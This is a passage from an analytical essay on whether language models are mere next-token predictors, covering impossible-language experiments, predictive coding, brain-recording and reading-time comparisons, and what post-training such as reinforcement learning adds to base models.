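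Studies of other languages disagree about how general this preference is. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 models on about 10 million words in each of twelve languages, using translations of the same sentences. In eleven of the languages, the real version had a lower average perplexity than every shuffled or reversed version. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring words made almost no difference. But perplexity did not separate all real languages from all impossible ones, since English with the words rearranged within each group of three had a lower perplexity than real Russian, Turkish or Arabic.

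Ziv and colleagues found no consistent preference for real languages over altered ones. They tested six alterations in nine languages, and the real language was easier in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. Some alterations were mild, such as swapping the first and third words of a sentence, but the count weights these the same as complete shuffles. Their tokeniser and training settings also differed from the earlier studies'. They reasonably reply that a real bias towards human languages shouldn't disappear because of such choices.

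Larger models show smaller differences. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, report how much each alteration raised perplexity:

| Alteration | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
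| Verb ending four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |

The Llama and Qwen models had already read trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so they only had to learn how the new language differed from English. The exact percentages are also doubtful. Ten different words have about 3.6 million possible orders, so even a model that knew which ten words were coming would have a perplexity of at least 4.5 on a random shuffle. Qwen's reported perplexity was 3.44, so the averages may include other, easily predicted tokens, such as padding.

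Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull were thus wrong to say that language models learn all such languages equally easily, but they were nearly right about some of them. This doesn't undermine the claim that grammar can be learned from text, because a learner can master English even if it could also learn reversed English. It is a bigger problem for the claim that a language model is a theory of human language, since a model that learns both equally well doesn't explain why no human community speaks reversed English. The explanation might lie partly in how people communicate or how languages change, which these experiments leave out.

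In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose changing the models to find out which biases matter. For example, researchers could weaken a transformer's nearly perfect memory for earlier words and see whether it then prefers human languages more strongly. Raising children on an impossible language to compare the results would be unethical, so researchers have to rely on linguists' judgments about which languages are impossible, and linguists do not fully agree.

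## Predictive coding and the Bayesian brain

If children learn some of their grammar by predicting words, this may be one case of something the brain does everywhere. A popular reply to "it's just a next-token predictor" uses this idea to argue that people are too. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander calls people next-sense-datum predictors. He suggests that a child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". He admits that this is oversimplified and that the analogy with language models is close but not exact.

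The reply draws on three claims about the brain that people often treat as one:

1. The brain's inferences approximate Bayes' theorem. This is the Bayesian-brain hypothesis.
2. The brain's circuits carry prediction errors, the differences between expected and actual signals. This is predictive coding in the strict sense.
3. The brain learns from prediction errors, by changing its connections so that it predicts better.

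Each of these could be true without the others. A pocket calculator can apply Bayes' theorem without computing any prediction errors. Cells in the retina seem to send the difference between the light at one point and a prediction based on neighbouring points (Jiang and Rao, 2021, *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function*). This is an efficient way to transmit an image, whether or not anything learns from the difference. The brain could also learn from another kind of error, since dopamine appears to signal errors in predicting rewards.

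### Perception as inference

An image on the retina could come from many scenes, so the brain needs assumptions to interpret it. Jiang and Rao give the example of a photograph of footprints that look hollow one way up and raised when the photograph is turned upside down. The brain seems to assume that light comes from above, so turning the photograph reverses what the shadows imply.

Some experiments match Bayes' theorem in detail. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had people judge the height of a ridge by sight and touch together. Suppose sight indicates 52 millimetres and touch 58, and the errors of touch are typically twice as large. The best estimate weights each sense by the inverse of its variance, so sight counts four times as much:

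$$\frac{4 \times 52 + 1 \times 58}{5} = 53.2$$

People's judgments came close to averages of this kind, and they relied more on touch when the researchers made the visual image noisier.

Critics think these successes are too easy to produce. In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised what they called Bayesian fundamentalism, which explains behaviour as the best response to an environment and ignores the mechanisms behind it. A year later, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis described many Bayesian explanations as "just-so stories". They argued that researchers can adjust the assumed prior beliefs, the noise and the penalties for error until almost any behaviour looks optimal.

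The ridge illustrates their complaint, because a modeller could make any answer between 52 and 58 millimetres optimal by choosing the right ratio of reliabilities for sight and touch. An answer of 55, for example, would be optimal if the two senses were equally reliable for that person. Ernst and Banks avoided this problem by measuring the reliability of each sense separately, then using those measurements to predict the combined judgments. Few models of more complex thought have such independent checks.

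Thomas Griffiths and three colleagues replied in 2012 that Bowers and Davis had misunderstood what Bayesian models are for. A Bayesian model shows what follows from certain assumptions about a problem, and researchers can use one without claiming that people are optimal. The framework as a whole may be impossible to refute, but so is the idea that the mind is a neural network, and in both cases researchers can test particular models. This is a fair defence of Bayesian modelling as a method, but it also means that the method gives less support to the "so are you" reply, because such a model may leave open how the brain reaches its answers. One of the small transformers described earlier, for example, reached nearly Bayesian beliefs without applying Bayes' theorem step by step.

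### Rao and Ballard's model

Predictive coding does make a claim about mechanism. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published its best-known model in 1999. They treated the visual cortex as a series of levels, each of which sends down a prediction of the activity in the level below. The lower level sends back the error, and the higher level uses it to correct its estimate.

Let $I$ be the brightness of the pixels in a small patch of an image, and let $r$ be the activity of neurons that represent possible causes, such as edges. A matrix of connection strengths $U$ turns this activity into a predicted patch, $Ur$. A higher level also sends down a prediction $r^{td}$ of what $r$ should be. In a simplified version of the model, the network minimises

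$$H = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\lVert I - Ur \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma_{td}^2}\lVert r - r^{td} \rVert^2$$

The variances $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_{td}^2$ measure how unreliable the input and the higher level's prediction are. At each step, the network updates its estimate by

$$r \leftarrow r + k\left[\frac{1}{\sigma^2}U^{\top}(I - Ur) + \frac{1}{\sigma_{td}^2}(r^{td} - r)\right]$$

where $k$ sets the size of the step. (The full model also has penalties for large activity and large connection strengths, and can pass $Ur$ through a curved function.)

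For example, a network might have one pixel and one neuron, with an input of 10, a connection strength of 2, both variances equal to 1 and $k$ equal to 0.1. The higher level predicts that $r$ will be 3. Starting from $r = 3$, the network predicts a brightness of 6, so the error is 4 and the estimate rises by 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 0.8, to 3.8. The next values are 4.2 and 4.4, and the estimate settles at 4.6, where the corrections from the input and the higher level's prediction cancel. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if that prediction is the prior. If the input variance were four times as large, the estimate would settle at 4.0, closer to the higher level's prediction.

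The errors also change the connections, but much more slowly:

$$\Delta U \propto (I - Ur)\,r^{\top}$$

At 4.6 the network predicts a brightness of 9.2, which leaves an error of 0.8. The connection then grows slightly stronger, so the same input will cause a smaller error next time. Jiang and Rao point out that each connection can be adjusted using only the signals available at its two ends. Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate gradients in a language model, has to send information about the error back through all the layers.

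The original model had only 20 neurons in its first layer and 32 in its second, and Rao and Ballard trained it on patches from five photographs, according to *Sparse deep predictive coding captures contour integration capabilities*. It still reproduced a puzzling property of the visual cortex, where some cells respond strongly to a short line but weakly to a longer one that extends beyond the area they monitor. Lines in natural scenes usually continue, so the model's higher level predicts the long line well and leaves little error to signal.

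Later experiments found signals that fit the theory. Jiang and Rao describe neurons in the visual cortex that respond when what a running mouse sees stops matching its movement. When a sound regularly accompanied an animal's running, the auditory cortex learned to respond to it less. Such results support the existence of error signals in particular circuits, but they don't show that the whole cortex works this way. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) describes the experimental support as varied and adds that researchers use "predictive coding" in several senses.

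### Reducing surprise by acting

Karl Friston extended the model into a theory of what brains, and perhaps all living things, do. As the review *Predictive Coding* (2021) explains, he recast it as variational inference, a method for approximating Bayesian inference when the exact calculation is too hard. The brain holds an approximate belief $q$ about the causes of its input and lowers a quantity called variational free energy:

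$$F = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(r)\,\Vert\,p(r \mid I)\big) - \ln p(I)$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief and the correct Bayesian answer. It is never negative, so $F$ is at least $-\ln p(I)$, the surprise of the input. Surprise has the same formula as a language model's loss on a token. A language model can calculate this loss exactly because it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. To calculate the probability of a visual scene, a brain would have to add up the contributions of all the scene's possible causes, so Friston proposes that it lowers $F$, an upper bound on surprise, instead. The two objectives are therefore closely related mathematically, whatever the differences between the systems.

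In Friston's theory, an organism can also reduce prediction error by acting, which he calls active inference. A thirsty person expects to feel a cup in their hand, and moves the hand until the expectation comes true. Jiang and Rao give the example of a traveller who chooses each action to reach the next expected landmark. They also suggest that babies learn from their seemingly random movements what each action will make them feel.

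A well-known objection is that a creature trying to avoid surprise would find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston and others answer that an animal expects to be fed and active, so starving in a dark room would surprise it greatly. Their answer solves the problem by counting needs as expectations, which is the kind of flexibility Bowers and Davis complained about.

The philosopher Andy Clark made these ideas widely known in *Whatever Next?* (2013), where he presented perception, attention and action as parts of one effort to reduce prediction error. In his account, prediction is useful to an animal mainly because the animal has a body to control.

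### Comparing brains with language models

The table compares these theories with a language model.

| | Brain, if the theories are right | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Activity at the level below, now and in the near future | The next token |
| When errors are computed | Continually, during perception | During training |
| What errors change | The current interpretation at once, and the connections more slowly | The weights |
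| Part played by action | Actions change the input, and can make predictions come true | None in pretraining; in use, the output becomes part of the input |

"Next-sense-datum predictor" is a loose description even of the brain in Rao and Ballard's model. Their original network predicted the current image, which is closer to reconstruction than to forecasting. Rao later added a matrix $V$ that carries the previous estimate, $r_{t-1}$, forward in time. The network first predicts $V r_{t-1}$ and then corrects this prediction with the new input. This version is closer to next-token prediction. Without the correction, it bases each new prediction on its own earlier ones, somewhat as a language model does when it generates text.

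Predictive-coding networks and transformers differ more in how they use prediction errors. A predictive-coding network perceives by revising its interpretation of the input until its errors are small. A transformer passes information up through its layers once for each token, and ordinary use doesn't involve computing an error. The model still responds to a surprising token, because later positions can attend to it. A transformer might learn to compute something like an error inside its layers, but its architecture doesn't require this. So language models are trained on prediction errors, and small transformers can make nearly Bayesian inferences, but neither fact makes them examples of predictive coding in the strict sense.

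Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues, including Friston and Clark, think the most important difference between language models and living organisms is that language models don't act. In *Generating Meaning* (2024), they argue that organisms learn their models of the world by acting in it, at first to control their bodies and stay alive. An animal's concept of food or of a path depends on what the animal can do with it. Language comes later and builds on these models. A language model instead learns passively from what people have written, so Pezzulo and colleagues think it lacks the grounding that makes words meaningful to people.

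Acting also helps an organism separate causes from correlations. Someone watching a barometer will notice that the needle falls before storms, but if they push the needle down, they will find that this doesn't bring a storm. An active learner can choose whichever experiment would resolve its uncertainty, while a network in pretraining is trained on whatever text comes next.

However, as Gomes and Shyam pointed out in reply to the octopus argument, text records what people found by experiment, so a passive learner can still learn that barometers don't cause storms. Many current models can also act, by running programs and reading the results, and some later training rewards them for doing this well. Pezzulo and colleagues could reply that such a model still has no body to keep alive. This difference may matter for meaning or for having interests of one's own, but there is less reason to think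 it would prevent a system from working out who committed a murder in a novel.

Alexander's premise therefore needs a qualification. The brain plausibly learns a good deal by predicting its input, but people also learn from rewards and from the effects of their actions, and nobody has shown that prediction accounts for most of human learning.

### Searching for prediction in brain recordings

Language offers a more direct comparison, because a person and a model can process the same words. Researchers record people's brain activity as they read or listen to a text, and a model's internal activity on the same text. They use part of the data to fit a linear regression that predicts the brain activity from the model's activity, then test it on the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual brain activity is called the brain score.

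Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 models in this way on three existing sets of recordings, two from fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen, and one from electrodes on the surface of the brain. They divided each score by an estimated ceiling, the highest correlation the noisy recordings would allow. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, reached close to 100% of the ceiling on two datasets and 32% on the other. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores ($r$ = 0.44). Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, was not related to brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language.

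The 100% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the ceilings were low, with correlations of only 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10% of the variation in the recordings, and the analysis treats the other 90% as noise. GPT-2 XL also averaged about 51% of the ceiling before any training, when it had not yet learned to predict words.

In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence that people predict a word before they hear it, which a brain score doesn't show. Nine people with epilepsy, who had electrodes on their brains, listened to a 30-minute podcast without being told to predict anything. In a separate test, 50 people guessed each of the podcast's 5,113 words from the ten before it. They were right 28% of the time on average, and the words they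 predicted well were mostly the ones GPT-2 predicted well ($r$ = 0.79).

The recordings contained information about a word up to 800 milliseconds before it began. When GPT-2's best guess was wrong, the activity before the word still matched the guess, while the activity afterwards matched the word people actually heard. About 400 milliseconds after a word began, activity was higher if GPT-2 had given the word a low probability. Goldstein and colleagues take this as evidence that brains and language models both continually predict the next word and register how unexpected it was once it arrives. They also say that the internal mechanisms differ.

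The brain may look further ahead than one word. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) analysed fMRI recordings of 304 people who listened to stories for 26 minutes on average. When they added information about seven upcoming words to GPT-2's activity, the average brain score rose most, by 23%, if the last of these words was eight words ahead, or about three seconds. Frontal regions seemed to look further ahead than temporal ones. The highest brain score with GPT-2 alone was a correlation of 0.23, so the gain is small in absolute terms. If this interpretation is right, the brain predicts, but its task differs from the one GPT-2 was trained on.

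### What else could explain the match

Prediction may not be the reason why language models fit brain data. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, suggest that a network trained to predict words discovers features that are useful for many purposes, and that the brain needs such features too. They took 97 representations from various language systems and tested them on fMRI recordings of five people who had each listened to about five hours of stories. They then compared how well each representation fitted the brain with three other measures:

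| Measure | Correlation with fit to the brain |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.847 |
| Predicting the other representations in general | 0.864 |
| Predicting features of an English-to-German translation system | 0.780 |

If the reasoning that favours prediction were applied to the last correlation, it would suggest that the brain aims to translate English into German, but none of the five participants spoke fluent German.

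Antonello and Huth also compared the twelve layers of GPT-2 Small. The ninth layer fitted brain activity best. The twelfth was better at predicting the next word, but explained nothing in any part of the cortex that the ninth didn't. This counts against the idea that the brain resembles a language model because both represent the next word. The brain could still be predicting something more abstract, such as the topic or the rest of a sentence, and they say that their results are not evidence against predictive coding itself. They would want a more precise statement of what abstract prediction implies before accepting evidence for it.

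The same doubt applies to brain activity that comes before a word. Words in a story depend on one another, so activity left over from earlier words can contain information about the next one. Goldstein and colleagues found that the effect remained after they removed information about the previous word, but the words before that one could also contribute. Antonello and Huth argue that information useful for prediction could be present for another purpose.

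Some of the earlier scores also had a technical problem. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. In the main dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences, with one scan per sentence. The earlier study had split the sentences at random into training and test data, so sentences from one passage often appeared in both. Brain activity changes slowly, which makes scans from the same passage similar whatever the text means. Feghhi and colleagues built a model that encoded only which scans were close together, with no information about language. It predicted the recordings better than GPT-2 XL did, and accounted for 81.5% of what GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in another.

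When they kept each passage together, two simple features, sentence length and position in the passage, fully accounted for the untrained network's score. Those two features and fixed representations of individual words explained most of the trained network's score, and context added only a little. Hadidi, Feghhi and Song, with two co-authors, later examined more models and datasets and concluded that random splits had contributed to "influential but spurious" findings. They add that many studies in the field avoid this mistake.

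Research in 2026 supports a limited resemblance between language models and the brain. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) reports that the correlations hold under other measures of similarity and occur only with models trained on human language, so a network's size alone does not explain the fit. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that models matched brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But the surprise values of words did not reproduce how the match varied across a model's layers. The study suggests that models and brains may share stable representations of words and their meanings without sharing the computations that use them.

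### Better predictors, worse models of readers

Reading times provide evidence that doesn't depend on brain scans. People tend to read a word more slowly when it is less predictable. Researchers measure this unpredictability as surprisal, a language model's loss on the word. They then test whether adding surprisal to other properties, such as word length and frequency, improves predictions of reading times.

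People usually take longer to read less predictable words. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites studies that found this effect in eleven languages. It also cites an analysis of more than 2.2 million English data points in which reading time rose in proportion to surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. A fall in probability from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore slows readers as much as a fall from 1 to 0.1. This suggests that people's expectations affect how they process words, although a word could also be slow to read because it is hard to fit into the sentence.

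If people read like language models, the models that predict text best should also fit reading times best. Early studies found this, as *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) recounts, but from 2022 onwards researchers found that among the larger transformers, surprisal matched human reading less well as the models grew and their predictions improved. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extended the finding to brain recordings.

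One explanation is that large models have learned more than most readers know. If a rare surname appears in a news story, a small model might give it a probability of 0.001, for a surprisal of 6.9 nats, while a large model trained on text about the person might give it 0.05, for a surprisal of 3.0. Most readers would find the name as unexpected as the small model's probability implies. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) describes this account, along with a proposal that reading times depend mainly on simple statistics about short sequences of words.

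These findings seem to conflict with Schrimpf and colleagues, who reported that models better at predicting the next word also fitted reading times better ($r$ = 0.67). But their study fitted reading times using hundreds or thousands of numbers from each model's last layer, while the later studies used a single surprisal value. *The Depth of a Prediction* cites a 2026 result that larger models do better on such tests mostly because they have more numbers to fit with, and that untrained networks of the same size show much of the same gain.

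Too much knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because models also underestimate some human difficulties. Readers slow down sharply at the end of "The horse raced past the barn fell", where they must reinterpret "raced" as "that was raced". Surprisal predicts a much smaller delay in such sentences than people show. Limiting a model's memory is an obvious remedy, and Kallini and Potts proposed something similar for studying impossible languages. But *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that a more human-like memory helped transformers learn language but worsened their fit to reading times.

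These findings show that a system can become much better at next-word prediction while becoming less like a human reader, so the shared task does not make the two converge. They don't rule out that people predict words.

### How far "so are you" goes

The comparison with brains can support the limited claim that a predictive objective does not by itself rule out thought. If brains learn largely by prediction, then at least one kind of system learns that way and still thinks. A critic would have to identify something else that language models lack, such as a body or the ability to act, and explain why thinking requires it. If the theory about brains turns out to be wrong, this argument loses its example, but the comparison with evolution supports the same claim.

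The comparison with the brain can't show that language models think, or that they think as people do. Even networks trained on the same sums with the same loss learned different methods, and a brain differs from a transformer in its architecture, its data and how it uses prediction errors.

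## How much later training contributes

Like people, present-day language models learn from rewards as well as from prediction. After pretraining, developers train a model further on instructions, human preferences and problems with checkable answers. A chatbot's abilities could therefore come from predicting text, from this later training, or from both.

### What each kind of training rewards

Instruction tuning trains a model to reproduce good answers token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to predict them, so this stage is still next-token prediction on carefully chosen text.

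Learning from human preferences rewards whole responses that people like. The contractors ranked several responses to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score $r$ that predicts their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

so a response that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more probable. This rewards predicted approval, which can differ from truth or quality.

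Where a rule can check the answer, developers don't need a reward model. A mathematical answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever reasoning led to it, and a program earns its reward by passing tests. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant method for training reasoning models. In a common version, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the training program compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

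$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and the others less probable. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, the model has no difference to learn from. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has only a 15% chance of getting at least one right answer in a group of 16. Partly correct answers earn no credit, which is the same problem that stopped networks from learning to search star graphs.

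All these methods change only the weights. The network still turns scores into probabilities for the next token, but after reinforcement learning those probabilities no longer estimate how a text would continue. Suppose 70% of web pages on some subject repeat a myth and 30% give the truth. The best predictor gives the myth a probability of 0.7 and has an average loss of 0.61 nats. If reinforcement learning moves 99% of the probability to the truth, the model answers more accurately, but its loss on those pages rises to 3.23 nats. *If Anyone Builds It* calls this departure from prediction "steering". In its example, ChatGPT is telling a joke that would probably end in a swear word, but it gives another punchline because its training discouraged swearing.

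### Piper and her critics

In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper argues that almost all the intelligent behaviour we see in AI comes from work done after a company has built the predictor. She asked the base model GPT-2 who was president in 1880. It continued her question as if it were part of a sentence and invented a president who resigned under fire. When she added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, it continued with a story about an old letter.

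A reader commenting on the column objected that language models are next-token predictors at every stage. In the reader's view, later training shifts the probabilities, but almost all the information is already in the base model.

Piper's examples show why a base model makes a poor assistant, but they don't support her claim of "almost all". GPT-2 dates from 2019, and she admits that the version on her laptop is very weak. Instruction tuning would not have turned it into Claude, which was editing a video game's code for her while she wrote. A fair test would compare the same model before and after later training.

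The contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 also received examples of how to follow instructions, so prompting could produce part of the improvement from later training. Ouyang and colleagues also report that GPT-3 could already summarise code and answer questions about it, but needed more careful prompting. But the contractors preferred even an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The smaller model is very unlikely to have contained more information, but it was more useful. Piper is mostly right about useful behaviour, though her critic may still be right about information.

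### Play-Doh and WD-40

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber give a philosophical argument that would support Piper. They think a thing's function can change if people use it for something new and also optimise it for that use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company does not seem to have changed the basic product for that purpose, so Grzankowski and his co-authors say its function is still only to displace water. They compare language models to Play-Doh because developers train the models to predict text and then optimise them to answer questions and give advice.

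I find this convincing as an account of what chatbots are for, but little follows from it about what they can do. WD-40 is good at lubricating, as the paper accepts, even though that isn't its function. A base model might reason well even if its only function is to predict text. A change of function doesn't require a new mechanism either, since a manufacturer can turn a cleaner into a toy by adding some dye.

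The argument also assumes that optimisation for new uses begins after pretraining. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a base model, mentions a "reasoning stage" and tests base models on hard mathematics. Developers who build a base model to solve problems are already optimising it for more than predicting typical web pages.

### What DeepSeek's training added

The Chinese company DeepSeek provided some of the best public evidence in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with reinforcement learning alone, giving it problems but no example solutions. The company rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its solutions also grew much longer, and it learned to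 check its steps and try alternatives.

The training used about 5.3 million sampled answers. Learning whether an answer is right provides at most one bit of information, so the feedback totals less than 0.7 megabytes, while the base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. As Piper's critic would expect, R1-Zero therefore can't have learned much of its mathematical knowledge from the rewards. But a little feedback can produce great skill. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human Go players by playing millions of games against itself, starting with only the rules. The results of those games also contained very little information, but the program used an enormous amount of computation to learn from them.

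DeepSeek's other models help to separate the effects of different stages:

| Model | Training after pretraining | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Preferred responses (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with rules | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1-Dev1 | Thousands of example solutions | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1 | Several rounds of both, plus learned preferences | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

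R1-Zero was almost as good at mathematics as the final model but much worse at doing what people asked. R1-Dev1 scored nearly four times as high as the base model after training on a few thousand examples, which are far too few to teach competition mathematics from scratch, so much of the ability was already in the base model. Some of the gain may have come from learning to present an answer properly, which base models often fail to do. DeepSeek's explanation is that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning then selected and improved.

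### Giving the base model more attempts

If reinforcement learning mainly selects among solutions that a base model can already produce, the base model should do much better when it has many attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the probability that a random selection of $k$ answers includes a correct one:

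$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53.

Suppose a base model has a 20% chance of solving one problem and a 1% chance of solving another. After reinforcement learning, the chances are 90% and zero, so the average pass@1 has risen from 10.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

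Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on competition problems and tested it on new problems from the same collection and on a separate set, MATH500:

| Model | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
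|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On AIME 2024, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Another model made from it by reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but don't give it new reasoning abilities. They argue that this is because the model learns only from its own samples, and there are so many possible texts that it rarely finds a good solution unlike those it already tends to write.

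The evidence is less uniform than this conclusion suggests. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six slightly beat the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts. Whether a solution is "already in" the base model is also a matter of degree, because every model gives every possible text some probability, and even random tokens would eventually spell out a proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that their base models succeeded within a realistic number of attempts. However, someone who samples 256 answers still has to identify the correct one.

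*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) avoids that difficulty by changing how a base model generates text, without further training or outside checking. The method raises the probability of each whole solution to a power, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If one solution has a probability of 0.3 and seven others have 0.1 each, raising them to the fourth power gives the first a probability of 0.92. The exact calculation is impossible for real text, so the method approximates it with extra computation. Its single answers were about as good as those of a leading reinforcement learning method, and sometimes better. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning gets much of its benefit by concentrating probability on solutions that the base model already favours.

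Yue and colleagues found that distillation, another kind of later training, did add abilities. In distillation, a model learns to predict solutions written by a stronger model. A Qwen model trained on R1's solutions did better than its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. Distillation uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, so their clearest example of later training adding an ability is itself next-token prediction.

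### Lucky answers and problems within reach

A model can also score well on pass@k by luck. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an answer only if another language model judged that the reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a Qwen model with reinforcement learning scored higher than its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised them. The advantage was small or disappeared on easier tests, and there was none on a test with many physics problems.

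This weakens Yue's conclusion but doesn't refute it. Yue and colleagues had read their base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it solved, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could clearly judge. That sample is small, but Wen and colleagues relied on a judge that can make mistakes. Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding answers alone favours sound reasoning, provided sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than faulty reasoning does. But the proof concerns reasoning that the model already sometimes produces, so it fits Yue's account of where the reasoning comes from.

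Part of the disagreement comes from not knowing what the base models had already seen. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems. Pretraining included problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of that length, whatever problems it used. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, improved results on those and on problems with 15 to 20. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct, so lucky answers can't explain the gain.

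Reinforcement learning also worked only if the model had seen enough relevant data in pretraining. When the researchers put the same kind of arithmetic in a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, reinforcement learning failed if that setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but worked if it made up at least 1%. The models had only 100 million weights, so the exact thresholds may not apply to larger ones. Still, the experiment explains how one study can find no new abilities on familiar mathematics while another finds them on less familiar tasks.

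Results on combining skills are similar. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement on two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem required both. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models to solve chains of small algebra problems. If the models had first seen examples of two-problem chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the models could solve each problem in the chain. *Select and Improve* notes that an earlier study did find that reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills.

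Once a model can combine skills at all, the ability may carry over to harder cases. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights trained on pairs of linked problems reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora found that models trained on the number game Countdown could also handle more numbers and new arrangements of operations, though some arrangements remained difficult. These studies suggest that reinforcement learning can do more than bring out existing solutions, but they give little reason to think it can build an ability from nothing.

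### Sutton's objection

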